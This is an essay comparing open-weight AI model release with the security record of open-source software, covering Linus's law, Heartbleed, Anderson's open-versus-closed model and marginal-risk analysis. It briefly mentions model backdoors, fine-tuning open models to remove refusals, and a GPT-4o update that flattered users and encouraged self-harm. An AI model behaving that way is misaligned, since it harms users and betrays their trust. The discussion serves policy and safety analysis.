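# Open source and the safety of AI: what the history of software and the web suggests

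## What open release means for software and for AI models

Open-source software has a licence that lets anyone read, use, change and share its source code, the text that programmers write and edit. Much of the world's computing depends on it. Linux, an operating system that companies and volunteers develop together in public, runs most web servers and, in the form of Android, most phones. *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don't Forget the Lessons of Open Source*, a 2024 post by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, cites an estimate that the world's open-source code cost $4.15 billion to produce and has created $8.8 trillion of value.

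Since 2023 a growing number of AI companies have released large language models, the systems behind chatbots, in a way that looks similar. Meta, the French firm Mistral, the Chinese firms DeepSeek and Alibaba and, from August 2025, OpenAI have let anyone download finished models and run them on their own machines. Supporters expect AI to follow the path of software, with outsiders finding flaws and making improvements. Opponents expect more systems that are shoddy or dangerous. Who is right depends a good deal on whether companies that "open" a model hand over the equivalent of source code, which they mostly do not.

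### What an open-source licence grants

Copyright lets an author stop other people from copying or changing a program, and a licence gives them permission to do some of these things. The usual test of whether a licence is open source is *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006), a list of ten conditions from the Open Source Initiative, which approves such licences. The author must supply the source code in "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program", and may not deliberately make it hard to read. Anyone may change the program and distribute the changed version. The licence may not exclude any person, group or field of work, so a program is not open source if its licence forbids use in business or genetic research. Most of the other conditions stop authors from restricting these permissions in other ways, such as by charging a royalty or requiring a separate secrecy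 agreement.

The Initiative insists on the right to modify because, it argues, being able to read code does too little for peer review and rapid improvement. People also have to be able to experiment and pass on the results. On this view, software gets better when many people try changes in public and the better versions win. But the ten conditions cover only permissions, so a program can meet them all even if it barely works and nobody except its author has ever read it. The author also may not exclude anyone, so criminals get the same licence as everyone else.

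### What a model consists of

Programmers write ordinary software line by line, whereas developers produce an AI model by training it. They choose an architecture (the layout of the calculations), fill it with numbers, and run training code, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers until the model's outputs fit a very large body of training data. The final numbers, called weights, determine what the model does. Using the model requires both the weights and inference code, the software that turns a request into an answer. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, changes the weights and so the model's behaviour.

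It is not obvious which part of an AI model corresponds to source code. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* contrasts a language model with the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Humans wrote the kernel, and developers can read its source and reliably rebuild the running program from it. A language model acquires its behaviour in training, often in ways that nobody can predict or explain, and even its makers struggle to repeat the training with the same result.

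The Open Source Initiative's solution is a second standard for AI, the Open Source AI Definition. It requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. To make this possible, the developer must publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers must share the data they legally can, say where to get data that others publish or sell, and describe the rest.

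That last allowance is contentious. Some critics want every training example published, because without them nobody can fully reproduce or inspect the model. The Initiative replies that such a rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche and shut out fields like medicine, where privacy law often prevents sharing. This seems right about the freedom to build, since a hospital could follow the published recipe with its own patients' records. It is less convincing about safety. CISA points out that when developers publish weights and training code without the data, users have only a limited ability to understand, verify or mitigate vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can exploit). Someone searching for a backdoor (hidden behaviour that another person planted and can trigger later) would want to see the data that the developer may hold back.

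Few well-known models meet even the softer standard. When volunteers tried out the definition, Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, and OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, passed, while Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the data recipe the definition requires. So when a company or a newspaper writes "open-source AI", it usually means that people can download the weights. Such a model is more accurately called an open-weight model. A fully open model also comes with its training data and training code, and a closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights.

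### Degrees of release

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than thirty countries and international organisations helped to review, distinguishes seven stages of openness, from a secret model to a fully open one. The table follows its scheme and most of its examples, with OLMo as the fully open case.

| Degree of release | Example | What a user can do | What a user cannot do |
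|---|---|---|---|
| Private | Flamingo (Google) | Read about it | Use it |
| Hosted application | Midjourney v7 | Make requests in the developer's own application | Connect the model to other software |
| Programming interface (API) | Claude 4 (Anthropic) | Send requests from the user's own software | Alter the model, or keep it if the developer withdraws it |
| API with fine-tuning | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Adapt the model to a task through the developer's service | Take the adapted model away |
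| Open-weight | DeepSeek R1 | Download, run, fine-tune and pass on the model | Inspect the training data or repeat the training |
| Weights, data and code, with restrictions | BLOOM (BigScience) | Also study how the developers trained it | Lawfully use it for purposes that the licence rules out |
| Fully open | OLMo (Ai2) | Also retrain it with changed data, for any purpose | Avoid the cost of the computing |

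Some releases fall between categories. In *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture, Lambert (2026) puts Nvidia's Nemotron models between open-weight and fully open, because Nvidia publishes much of the data but not all of it.

The largest change comes between the fourth row and the fifth. While a model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can watch how people use it, block an account, correct a fault for everyone at once or switch the model off. Once people have the weights, the developer can do none of this. A hospital can run DeepSeek R1 on patient records without sending them to anyone, and a fraudster can fine-tune the same model until it stops refusing to help with fraud. DeepSeek will not see either use. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five properties that distinguish open-weight models. More people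 can get them, users can customise them more freely and run them on their own machines, and the developer can neither take them back nor easily monitor their use. The paper attributes the benefits mainly to the first three properties. Worries about misuse centre on the last two, though free customising also lets users strip out safeguards.

Licences for open-weight models differ a great deal. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) found that Meta's Llama 3.2 failed the Open Source Definition on several counts. Its licence excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users and listed forbidden uses, which broke the rules against excluding groups and restricting fields of work. Meta could fix those failures by rewording the licence, but it also withheld the training data, and so did not release the model in the preferred form for modification. Meta's new Muse Spark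 Open also restricts larger businesses. According to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, a business with more than $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement before it can sell access to the model, whereas DeepSeek sets no such limit. Terms like these constrain cloud companies but do very little to stop criminals, who can ignore them.

### Three meanings of democratisation

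Companies often describe open release as "democratising AI". Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, pulled apart the different things that people mean by this. Sometimes they mean wider use: more people can work with the technology, as when Stability AI promoted its image generator Stable Diffusion as a tool for billions. Sometimes they mean wider development. More than 1,000 volunteers around the world built BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. And sometimes they mean a wider say in decisions about AI, through legislation, public hearings or citizens' assemblies. (They add a wider sharing of profits, which matters less for questions of safety.)

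These aims can conflict. An AI tool that proposes new drugs can also propose new poisons, and few people outside pharmaceutical research need to run one. If the public, when asked, preferred to limit it to licensed laboratories, giving people more say in decisions would mean fewer could use the tool, though patients everywhere could still get the medicines. Seger and colleagues conclude that the public's say takes precedence, since wider use and development are good only if the people affected want them. They suggest that anyone who just means "available to everyone" should write "broad accessibility".

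The head of Stability AI defended open release as protection against a "centralised, unelected entity" in control of the most powerful technology, yet his own company chose to publish without a vote. Closed developers are no more democratic, and Kapoor and colleagues note that they alone decide what their models will and will not do. People who hold the weights can change how their own copies behave, so open release does spread some decisions, but the company still decides whether to publish.

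### Poor quality, accidents and misuse

People who predict that open development will produce "bad AI" mean three things by it. The first is poor quality, such as a model that translates clumsily or gets sums wrong and wastes its users' time. The second is accidental harm, where someone relies on a model for something important and it fails in a way that injures people or lets an intruder into a system. The third is deliberate misuse.

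CISA distinguishes misuse from accident by whether the deployer, meaning whoever runs the model, wants the harm. Misuse includes cyberattacks and sexual images of a real person made without consent, while an accident might be a security hole in a model that a power company uses. The two need different remedies. A power company will gladly accept a better-built model and install repairs, so protections inside the model can work, and published training data help outsiders check it. A malicious deployer will remove the protections. CISA expects many of them to fail against such deployers, so it looks instead to defences outside the model, such as software that resists attack however the attacker found the weak point, and support for victims.

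Openness could make accidents rarer and misuse easier at the same time, and much of the disagreement comes from some people arguing about accidents while others argue about misuse. Open weights also change who deploys the model. A fraudster using a closed model is a customer of a company that does not want the fraud, but one who downloads the weights can run the model without going through such a company.

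### The two claims about software's history

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the best-known case for openness in 2024, alongside a release of Llama. He argued that Linux began behind the closed versions of Unix, an older family of operating systems, and eventually outperformed and replaced many of them because so many people could work on it. He expected AI to go the same way and said future Llama models might lead the industry. He also claimed that open models would be safer than closed ones, which goes further than saying that their benefits outweigh their risks. He borrowed the reasoning from software, where enough people looking at the code will find and repair each flaw, whereas outsiders have to take a closed company's word that its models are safe. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, added that a few proprietary systems mediating everyone's information would be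 more dangerous in the short term than any imagined catastrophe from open ones.

Others accept most of this history but deny that it applies to AI models. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues grant in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that open-sourcing has brought substantial net benefits for most software, in a passage that the Georgetown research centre CSET quotes as typical of this view. They argue that the risks of some highly capable models in the near future may be extreme enough to outweigh the benefits. Others point out that model weights are not source code. Without the training data, outsiders cannot rework a model as they can a program, so the process that improved Linux may never start. A general-purpose model also has abilities that nobody individually designed, some of them useful for harm, whereas even a faulty program can do more or less only what its programmers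 built it to do. Even the Open Source Initiative, which promotes open source software, writes of AI and software that "drawing comparisons between them is rarely productive".

Zuckerberg's forecast about capability has not come true so far. On an index that Mozilla reproduces, the four strongest models on 1 September 2026 were closed and the next four were open. Meta now keeps its most advanced model, Muse Wonder, to itself. According to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Alexandr Wang of Meta said security and performance were the reasons the company generally does not release its best technology. Meta's change of policy is weak evidence about the argument, though, because the company had commercial motives in 2024 and has them now. The closed models' lead in capability also does not show whether closed or open models are safer.

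### Marginal risk and the closed alternative

Almost any useful technology helps some criminals, so knowing that an open-weight model can do harm doesn't help us much in deciding whether to publish it. Kapoor and colleagues propose asking about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. Their six-step method is easiest to follow in a case they worked through, sexual images of real people made without consent.

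The analysis of fake sexual images of real people has six steps. The first identifies the threat and who is behind it, here mostly individuals and online groups targeting acquaintances or celebrities. The second covers the risk that existed without open models. People had long used Photoshop to make such images, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 of them with older techniques. The third covers existing defences, which consisted largely of platforms taking the images down. The fourth covers what open models added. A user could now fine-tune a model on one particular person, after which people with no skill could produce the images, and there were already documented victims. The fifth covers how easily society can defend itself against the added risk. Nobody can withdraw the models, because they run on a laptop or a phone, but platforms can still act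 against models tailored to this purpose. The sixth states the assumptions, among them that abusers will move to small or encrypted services. The analysis found the marginal risk to be considerable.

For automated searches for software vulnerabilities, the same steps led them to call the added risk from open models low. They knew of no case in which a malicious user had succeeded with an open model, attackers already had good tools, and defenders could run the same searches on their own systems first. They made this assessment in February 2024 and assumed that the balance between attackers and defenders would not shift dramatically as models improved. Two years later, Bengio and colleagues described AI agents that find previously unknown flaws, and criminals and state-linked groups that use AI tools in real operations. This does not show that the added risk is now high, since defenders have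 the agents too, but the 2024 assessment can't be assumed to still hold.

The answer also depends on what the open model is compared with. An open-weight model that gives accurate information about a dangerous virus adds little risk if the same information is on the web. Compared with the same model behind an API, it may add more, because the developer could have refused the request or closed the account. How much more depends on how well closed release works in practice, and assuming that a closed model never leaks and always refuses would overstate the difference. Users who can fine-tune a closed model through its API can sometimes remove its safeguards. In 2023 Meta restricted its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week people were sharing the weights on a file-sharing network. Google Research withheld the code for a technique that teaches an image generator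 to copy a style or subject, and one person rebuilt it for Stable Diffusion in 11 days and published it.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that marginal risk alone is not enough to decide whether to release a model. Their method does not weigh the benefits of publishing or the drawbacks of withholding, and it cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of. Bengio and colleagues add that small increases in risk accumulate. Suppose each new open model raises some risk by 5 per cent over what was already available. Every developer can truthfully call its own contribution minor, but after ten releases the risk would be about 63 per cent higher. A developer deciding on one model will naturally compare it with the models already out, but a government that wants to know how risk is changing across the whole series has to compare each model with the same starting point.

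## Whether publishing source code leads to fewer flaws

Zuckerberg's argument that open models will be safer rests on a rule known as Linus's law: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." The programmer Eric Raymond wrote it in a late-1990s essay on why Linux worked so well, and named it after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux. A bug is a mistake in a program, and a shallow one is easy to find and fix. Some bugs are also vulnerabilities, so if the rule is right, publishing source code should make software safer as well as more reliable.

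### Linus's law and the conditions it needs

Before Linux, most developers thought that a complex program needed a small team that spent months looking for bugs before each release. In *Release Early, Release Often*, Raymond likened this to building a cathedral. Torvalds instead released new versions constantly, sometimes more than once a day in the early 1990s, and relied on his users to find many of the bugs. Raymond's longer statement of Linus's Law is that with enough testers and co-developers, people will pin down almost every problem quickly and the fix will be obvious to someone. The person who finds a problem need not be the one who fixes it, and Torvalds thought that finding it was harder.

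Raymond expected this to work for two main reasons. The search for bugs is easy to divide among many people, because each has to talk to the project's coordinator but not to all the others. People also bring different tools and experience, so a bug that baffles one may be plain to another. His evidence was mostly Linux, which he thought would have collapsed under its own mistakes if the law were false. That is weak evidence, since Linux could also have survived because a few very good programmers checked the code that went in.

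Microsoft's *Linus's Law aka Many Eyes Make All Bugs Shallow* (2006) points out that Raymond's law is about testers, not people reading code, and that a closed program can also have many testers. Microsoft had an obvious interest in this reading, but it is fair. But publishing the source code also lets testers who hit a problem read the code, work out the cause and propose a repair.

Publishing source code helps only if people examine it, and an open-source licence does not guarantee that they will, as Meshed Insights' *Heartbleed and Lessons Learned* (2014) points out. Marcus Ranum, a security expert, published an early firewall toolkit that more than 2,000 sites were using at one time, but only 10 people sent him comments or fixes.

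People who read the code also have to understand it. In Coding Horror's *Given Enough Money, All Bugs Are Shallow*, the programmer Jeff Atwood observes that most users only see the outside of a program. Reading someone else's code closely is harder than writing your own, and few programmers know enough about security to audit it. A simple model from Witten, Landwehr and Caloyannides (2001) shows how much this can matter. If N people each find a given flaw at an average rate r, the group needs about 1/(N × r) to find it. Suppose, for illustration, that 500 volunteers look at a program so rarely that each would need 1,000 years to find the flaw, while each of four paid auditors would need one year. The volunteers would find it in two years on average, and the auditors in three months.

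Someone then has to fix the flaws that people find. Atwood quotes a developer who says that most people who hit a real bug will report it and wait to see whether the programmer fixes it. A project with thousands of users and one programmer can receive reports much faster than the programmer can handle them.

Robert Glass, a veteran software engineer, listed Linus's law among the fallacies in his book *Facts and Fallacies of Software Engineering* (2003). One of his objections, as easterbrook.ca's *Do Many Eyes Make All Bugs Shallow?* (2009) reports it, is that a bug's depth doesn't depend on how many people look for it. This is true but does little to weaken the law, because Raymond had already allowed that extra testers don't make the deepest bug less complex and only raise the odds that one of them has the right experience for it.

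Glass's objection about numbers is better. Research on code review suggests that the useful number of reviewers is between two and four, and that additional reviewers find bugs at a much lower rate. If so, a project benefits greatly from its first three competent readers and hardly at all from going from 300 to 3,000. The crowd around an open project probably does somewhat better than this, because its members run the program on different machines for different purposes, whereas reviewers tend to read the same code in the same way. Glass also complained that nobody had produced evidence for the law, but he did not claim that open source is worse than closed, as Petersen notes in a review of the book.

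### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is an open-source library, a package of code that other programs call on. Web servers use it to encrypt their connections (the "s" in "https"). In 2011 Robin Seggelmann, then a doctoral student in Germany, wrote code for an OpenSSL feature called Heartbeat, which lets a computer check that the machine at the other end of a connection is still there. The computer sends a short message and a number giving the message's length, and the other machine sends the same message back.

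OpenSSL never compared a message's stated length with its real one. If a message was four characters long but its stated length was 40,000, OpenSSL copied 40,000 characters, starting with the four it had received and continuing into adjacent server memory, and sent them all back. An attacker could obtain up to about 64 kilobytes this way with one request. The data might be worthless, or it might include passwords or the secret key that protects the server's traffic. The fix added a check that discards any message whose stated length exceeds its real one.

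Stephen Henson, one of OpenSSL's four core developers, reviewed Seggelmann's code, missed the error and added the code to the project on 31 December 2011. The error reached users in version 1.0.1, released on 14 March 2012. Henson was competent, but OpenSSL ran on very little money and lacked two or three more reviewers.

Two years later, on 21 March 2014, Neel Mehta, who worked on security at Google, found the flaw. Google repaired its own servers the same day and told the OpenSSL team on 1 April. On 2 April Codenomicon, a Finnish security firm, found the flaw independently and reported it to Finland's national cybersecurity centre. When the OpenSSL team learned that two groups had found it, the team decided to publish a repaired version, which it released on 7 April.

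*The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, estimates that among the million most popular websites, between 24 and about 55 per cent of those offering encrypted connections had been vulnerable. The paper gives a range because many large sites had repaired their servers before the scans began. The upper limit comes from the scans, in which about 60 per cent of these sites supported Heartbeat and 91 per cent of those ran server software known to be affected. The lower limit comes from data collected before the announcement. Just under a third of the sites then supported newer encryption standards that OpenSSL had introduced in the same version as Heartbeat, and 73 per cent of those ran affected server software. At least 44 of the 100 most popular sites had been vulnerable.

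Two days after the announcement, Durumeric and colleagues estimated that 2.0 million servers across the internet were still exposed. This is probably a little low, because their scanner had a bug and wrongly cleared between 6.5 and 10.5 per cent of the machines it tested. Kudelski Security's *Heartbleed Let's Patch the Internet* (2014), a separate scan between 10 and 13 April, found about 1.5 million exposed out of 30 million. By 4 June, 3.1 per cent of the popular encrypted sites were still vulnerable.

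Durumeric and colleagues searched traffic recorded at four sites and found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw before 7 April. Almost 700 sources then tried to exploit it, the earliest within a day of the announcement. Traffic at four sites is a small sample of all internet traffic, so a careful attacker with few targets could have escaped notice.

Heartbleed refutes the strong form of Linus's law. Anyone could read OpenSSL's code, a large part of the web depended on it, and the mistake was simple, yet it lasted two years. The people who found it were security specialists, as Atwood would predict. Heartbleed is much weaker evidence about whether open code is worse than closed code. Microsoft's closed web server did not have the flaw, but neither did GnuTLS and NSS, two other open-source libraries that do the same job as OpenSSL. We also can't tell from Heartbleed how many simple mistakes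 sat unnoticed for two years in closed programs, where outsiders are less likely to find them or learn how long they had been there.

### Why opening the code might make no difference

Publishing source code helps both attackers and defenders look for flaws. In 2002, Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, presented a model of how this affects security in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*. He found that, under certain assumptions, opening a program helps both sides by the same factor, so it ends up as secure as it would have been closed. Anderson started from a fact that engineers of safety-critical software already knew, that getting a large program to run for 100,000 hours between failures takes at least about 100,000 hours of testing.

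The reason is that testers find the common bugs first. Take a bug that random testing turns up at an average rate of ε times an hour. The chance that it survives t hours of testing is $e^{-\varepsilon t}$, so a bug that shows up every ten minutes is almost certain to be gone by the end of the first day, and one that shows up every ten years is almost certain to remain. A large program has bugs of every kind, with many more rare ones than common ones. In Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, a later and fuller version, the proof arrives at a spread in which the number of bugs with rates near ε is proportional to 1/ε. Each surviving bug adds its own rate to the program's total rate of failure, which after t hours of testing comes to

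$$E(t) = \int \varepsilon \cdot \frac{K}{\varepsilon} \cdot e^{-\varepsilon t}\, d\varepsilon \approx \frac{K}{t}$$

where K depends on how good the code was to begin with (a lower K means better code). Twice as much testing halves the rate of failure. The same reasoning applies to vulnerabilities alone, if there are enough of them to do statistics on, and then E is the rate at which an attacker finds a way in.

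Suppose that people without the source code need λ times as long to find any given bug. Anderson cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature software. At 5, he notes, a bug that takes ten minutes to find with the source takes nearly an hour without it. If only the attackers lack the source, their rate of success falls to K/(λt). If the defenders lack it too, their t hours of testing accomplish only what t/λ hours would have with the source. Replacing t with t/λ brings the attackers' rate back to K/t.

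The table applies this to a program that defenders have tested for 10,000 hours, with K set to 1 and λ to 5. The figures are illustrative, except for Anderson's result that 10,000 hours of testing gives 10,000 hours between failures whether or not the testers have the source.

| Who has the source code | What the defenders' testing is worth, in hours with source | Average time an attacker needs to find a flaw |
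|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 10,000 hours | 10,000 hours |
| Neither side | 2,000 hours | 10,000 hours |
| Defenders only | 10,000 hours | 50,000 hours |
| Attackers only | 2,000 hours | 2,000 hours |

A software company whose staff have the source while attackers do not gets much less protection than the third row shows, Anderson argues, because staff do only a small part of the testing. Dozens of employees may work on a program for months, but tens of thousands of outsiders then test it without the source, and their total hours soon far exceed the employees'. Suppose 50 employees test for 1,000 hours each and 20,000 outsiders for 500 hours each, again with λ at 5. The employees' 50,000 hours count in full and the outsiders' 10 million count as 2 million. An attacker without the source then needs about 10.25 million hours to find a flaw, about 2 per cent more than the 10.05 million needed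 if the company publishes the code and everyone tests with it.

That small difference depends on the outsiders using the source. If they go on testing without reading it, their hours are still worth only 2 million, while the attackers, who now read everything, need about 2 million hours instead of 10 million. Raymond's conditions therefore matter more in Anderson's model than in Raymond's own account, because publishing code that nobody on the defending side reads gives the attackers a fivefold advantage instead of merely failing to help.

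Heartbleed suggests another problem with counting users as testers. Correctly written software states the true length of its messages, so no amount of ordinary traffic would have exposed the missing check. Many security flaws appear only when someone sends an input that no normal user would send. Finding them depends on the hours people spend trying to break the program, and a company's own security staff may do a large share of that work. The third row of the table is therefore more realistic for a company that employs such staff than for one that does not.

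### What upsets the balance

Anderson never claimed that real open and closed systems are equally secure. He compared his result to a theorem in economics which shows that, under ideal conditions, different kinds of auction raise the same amount of money. Governments selling licences for mobile phone networks found that small changes in the rules made a huge difference to what they earned, and the theorem is useful because it directs attention to the conditions that real auctions break. His own model assumes that flaws are numerous and unrelated, that people find them at random, and that someone fixes each one at once. Real software departs from this in many ways, and he lists more than a dozen. These seem the most important:

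- Repairs take time. IBM at one point fixed bugs in its mainframe software, on average, the eighth time that customers reported them. Customers also put off installing repairs that might break something else. While they wait, a published flaw helps only attackers.
- Flaws come in families. The specialised processors that protect cash-machine PINs were around for some twenty years with little outside attention. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Obscurity had kept both sides away, and the defenders had little to fall back on when it ended.
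- Code may start out better in open projects. Programmers who expect strangers to read their work may take more care, and commercial deadlines make good programmers careless. This lowers K.
- New code brings new bugs. Companies add features to please as many customers as they can, while volunteers tend to fix what annoys them, so closed programs may grow complicated faster.
- Testers differ in motive. Users of Linux may be more willing and able to report a problem than Windows users, who restart the machine and carry on. But hostile testers find more than friendly ones. When Sky encrypted the television channel that showed *Star Trek* in the early 1990s, students in Germany who could no longer get it legally put a great deal of energy into breaking the encryption.
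- Vendors have reasons to keep quiet. Anderson's team often found that firms repaired a flaw only after bad publicity. One firm used up the whole grace period before publication arguing over which department was to blame.
- Attackers choose where to look. A hostile government can put its best people on one dull component, such as the Linux code that handles smartcards, which no volunteer reads for pleasure.
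- Defenders free-ride. Where a system's safety depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, each user does too little and relies on the others.

The last two points count against open projects, and they are versions of the same problem. A component is protected by the scrutiny it actually gets, and letting everyone read its code does not make anyone responsible for doing so. The points about deadlines and secrecy count against closed vendors. The others can go either way, depending on the project.

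Anderson made a rough check using the software of his day. Linux and Windows each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, and Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users. If those users were all equally good testers, Windows should have been 10 to 20 times more reliable. It clearly wasn't, so he inferred that Linux made up the difference through better code or better testing. The comparison is suggestive at most, because the number of reported vulnerabilities depends on how hard people searched as well as how many flaws there were.

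Another departure from the ideal changes the answer more drastically. Suppose a program has a million flaws, each so obscure that random testing would take a billion hours to find it. An attacker will find one of them after about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours will find about 1,000, which leaves a 99.9 per cent chance that the attacker's flaw is not among them. This calculation is Anderson's, and it doesn't depend on whether the program is open. If the owner then publishes the source and everyone searches five times faster, the defender's million hours remove about 5,000 flaws, still only 0.5 per cent of the total, while the attacker needs 200 hours instead of 1,000. Opening the code helps both sides equally only if defenders can remove a substantial share of the flaws.

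### Whether flaws run out

In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2004), the security engineer Eric Rescorla looked at databases of published vulnerabilities and concluded that finding and fixing flaws reduced the number remaining very slowly, if at all. The data were consistent with a constant rate of discovery. He argued, and Anderson repeats, that publishing and fixing flaws might therefore do more harm than good, since the repaired software is hardly any safer and anyone who has not installed the repair is now an easy target.

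*Milk or Wine: Does Software Security Improve with Age?* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) examines OpenBSD, an open-source operating system whose developers are known for auditing their code and take security more seriously than most. The study covered fifteen versions over seven and a half years and traced each reported vulnerability to the version that introduced it. Of these vulnerabilities, 62 per cent had been present from the start of the study. The rate at which people reported these old flaws fell significantly, in the statistical sense, so fewer were left to find. The decline was slow, however, and half of the old flaws lasted at least 2.6 years after the study began.

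This supports the middle position between Raymond and Rescorla, that searching for flaws helps but takes years. It also shows that old code deserves attention. Anderson expected new code to dominate a program's reliability, but 61 per cent of the lines in the latest OpenBSD dated from the start of the study or earlier, and that code had roughly its share of the flaws. However, Ozment and Schechter studied only OpenBSD, with no closed system for comparison, and could not tell whether reports fell because fewer flaws remained or because researchers had lost interest in the old code.

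### Comparing open and closed programs

The most direct comparison is *Is Open Source Security a Myth?* (Schryen, 2011), which examined the published vulnerabilities of seventeen widely used packages, eight open and nine closed. The severity of the flaws did not differ significantly between the two groups. How well a vendor patched depended more on its own policy than on whether its code was open. An earlier paper (Schryen, 2009) compared how often new vulnerabilities appeared. They appeared more often in the open packages in half of the cases, and there was no difference in the rest.

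The higher count for the open packages could mean that they are less secure, but it could equally mean that more people searched them and published what they found. If outsiders have found and published 40 of the 100 flaws in an open program and 20 of the 200 in a closed one, the open program has twice as many published flaws but only 60 unknown ones, compared with 180 in the closed program. Closed vendors can also repair flaws that their own staff discover without announcing them, so those flaws never reach the databases. None of this shows that the open packages were more secure, and no count of published flaws can settle the question.

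Anderson's model predicts that, with steady testing and no new code, discoveries of flaws will slow down. In Schryen's earlier paper, however, the number of published vulnerabilities grew at a constant rate, or at a series of constant rates, for 14 of the 17 packages. This doesn't refute the model, because vendors kept adding code over those years and more people looked for flaws, either of which could hide a decline. But it suggests that few users will ever see discoveries in their software slow down as the model predicts.

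Coverity, which sells a tool for scanning source code, avoided the problem of uneven searching by running the same tool on open-source projects and its customers' closed programs. For 2012 it reported finding 0.69 defects per thousand lines of C and C++ code in the open-source projects and 0.68 in the closed programs. For 2013 the figures were 0.59 and 0.72. The gap is small and changed direction within a year, so it's hard to see a general advantage for either side. Both samples were also unusual, because the closed programs belonged to companies that cared enough about quality to buy the tool, and the open projects had signed up for scanning and could fix the defects it found.

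The tool also detects only certain kinds of mistake. In an earlier round of scanning, funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, eleven projects, including the programming languages Python and PHP, reached zero defects, meaning none that the tool could report. Coverity acknowledged in April 2014 that its scanner did not yet detect Heartbleed. Such defect counts are a reasonable measure of how tidy a program is but a poor guide to whether an attacker can get in.

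Two other studies examine whether having more people work on open source code makes it better. *Secure Open Source Collaboration* (Meneely and Williams, 2009) compared files in the Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4 kernel that had known vulnerabilities with those that had none. Files that nine or more developers had changed were 16 times more likely to have a vulnerability than files changed by fewer. This is only indirect evidence against Linus's law, which is about people finding mistakes, because the study counted people writing code. Large, complicated and important files also attract more developers, contain more flaws and are searched harder by attackers and researchers, so the study can't show that the extra developers caused the flaws. Meneely and Williams also found more vulnerabilities in files where otherwise separate groups of developers had worked, which they took as support for the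 law.

Amit and Feitelson (2020) measured the share of changes to a project that fix bugs, and compared popular and less popular projects from the same organisation. At Google this share was 27 per cent higher in the popular projects. Google is unlikely to hold its most popular projects to a lower standard, so they concluded that popularity helps people find bugs. This is some of the better evidence for Raymond's claim that more users find more bugs, but all the projects were open. The comparison shows the benefit of having users, which closed programs also have, and gives little evidence of the benefit of letting them read the code.

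Anderson suggested comparing how reliability grows in the open and closed versions of a program that has split in two. Both versions would start with the same code and the same flaws, which would remove the largest source of doubt in Schryen's and Coverity's comparisons. Researchers would still need to know how much effort people put into looking for flaws in each version, and usually only the vendor knows that for a closed program.

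## What outsiders can find and fix in a published AI model

Raymond and Anderson disagreed about how much it helps to let strangers read source code, but both could assume that strangers would understand it. A programmer can read the instructions in OpenSSL's source, which other programmers wrote, and see what the program does. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets numbers that nobody wrote, and can't tell what the model will do by reading them. Outsiders can still learn a lot from the weights, mostly by running experiments on the model, but it is harder for them to explain what they find and much harder to contribute a fix.

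### Why weights are not like source code

Programmers can review the code that runs a model as they would any other code, and malware scanners help, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains. But that code mostly describes how to combine the weights, and fine-tuning can change what the model does without changing the code.

The Heartbleed bug was a missing check at a particular point in OpenSSL's code, and anyone who noticed it could say what was wrong and how to fix it. A model that gives bad medical advice has no line about medicine to correct, because its advice comes from billions of numbers that also contribute to everything else the model does. According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, engineers can take apart an ordinary program and map its behaviour even without its source, but AI models are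 nowhere near that transparent. Although this overstates how well anyone can map a large program, ordinary programs are still more transparent than AI models.

Someone who finds a security bug in open-source software can often work out why it occurs and how to prevent others like it. Nobel and colleagues illustrate how AI models differ with the word "delve", which some chatbots use far too often. One guess is that the training data included a lot of formal Nigerian English, where the word is common. People with the weights can count how often a model writes "delve", but they can't confirm where the habit came from without the training data.

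### What outsiders can do with the weights

The simplest benefit is that researchers with their own copy can run as many prompts as they can afford, including ones that would get an account closed on a hosted service, and they control all the settings. The copy also stays the same, so a second team can repeat the first team's test on an identical model, whereas the developer of a hosted model may have updated or withdrawn it in the meantime.

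Hosted services can also leave out information that testers need. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of average precision, a standard measure of how well a system ranks harmful content above harmless content. Computing it requires the system's probability scores, which the hosted services examined in the paper, including GPT-4, did not supply.

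Still, outsiders can find serious faults in a closed model just by using it. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*).

Researchers need a model's weights to study what happens inside it while it works. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into features, many of which seem to represent something a person can recognise. François and colleagues say that Gemma Scope, a published set of sparse autoencoders for Google's open-weight Gemma 2 models, could help safety research a good deal in the long run.

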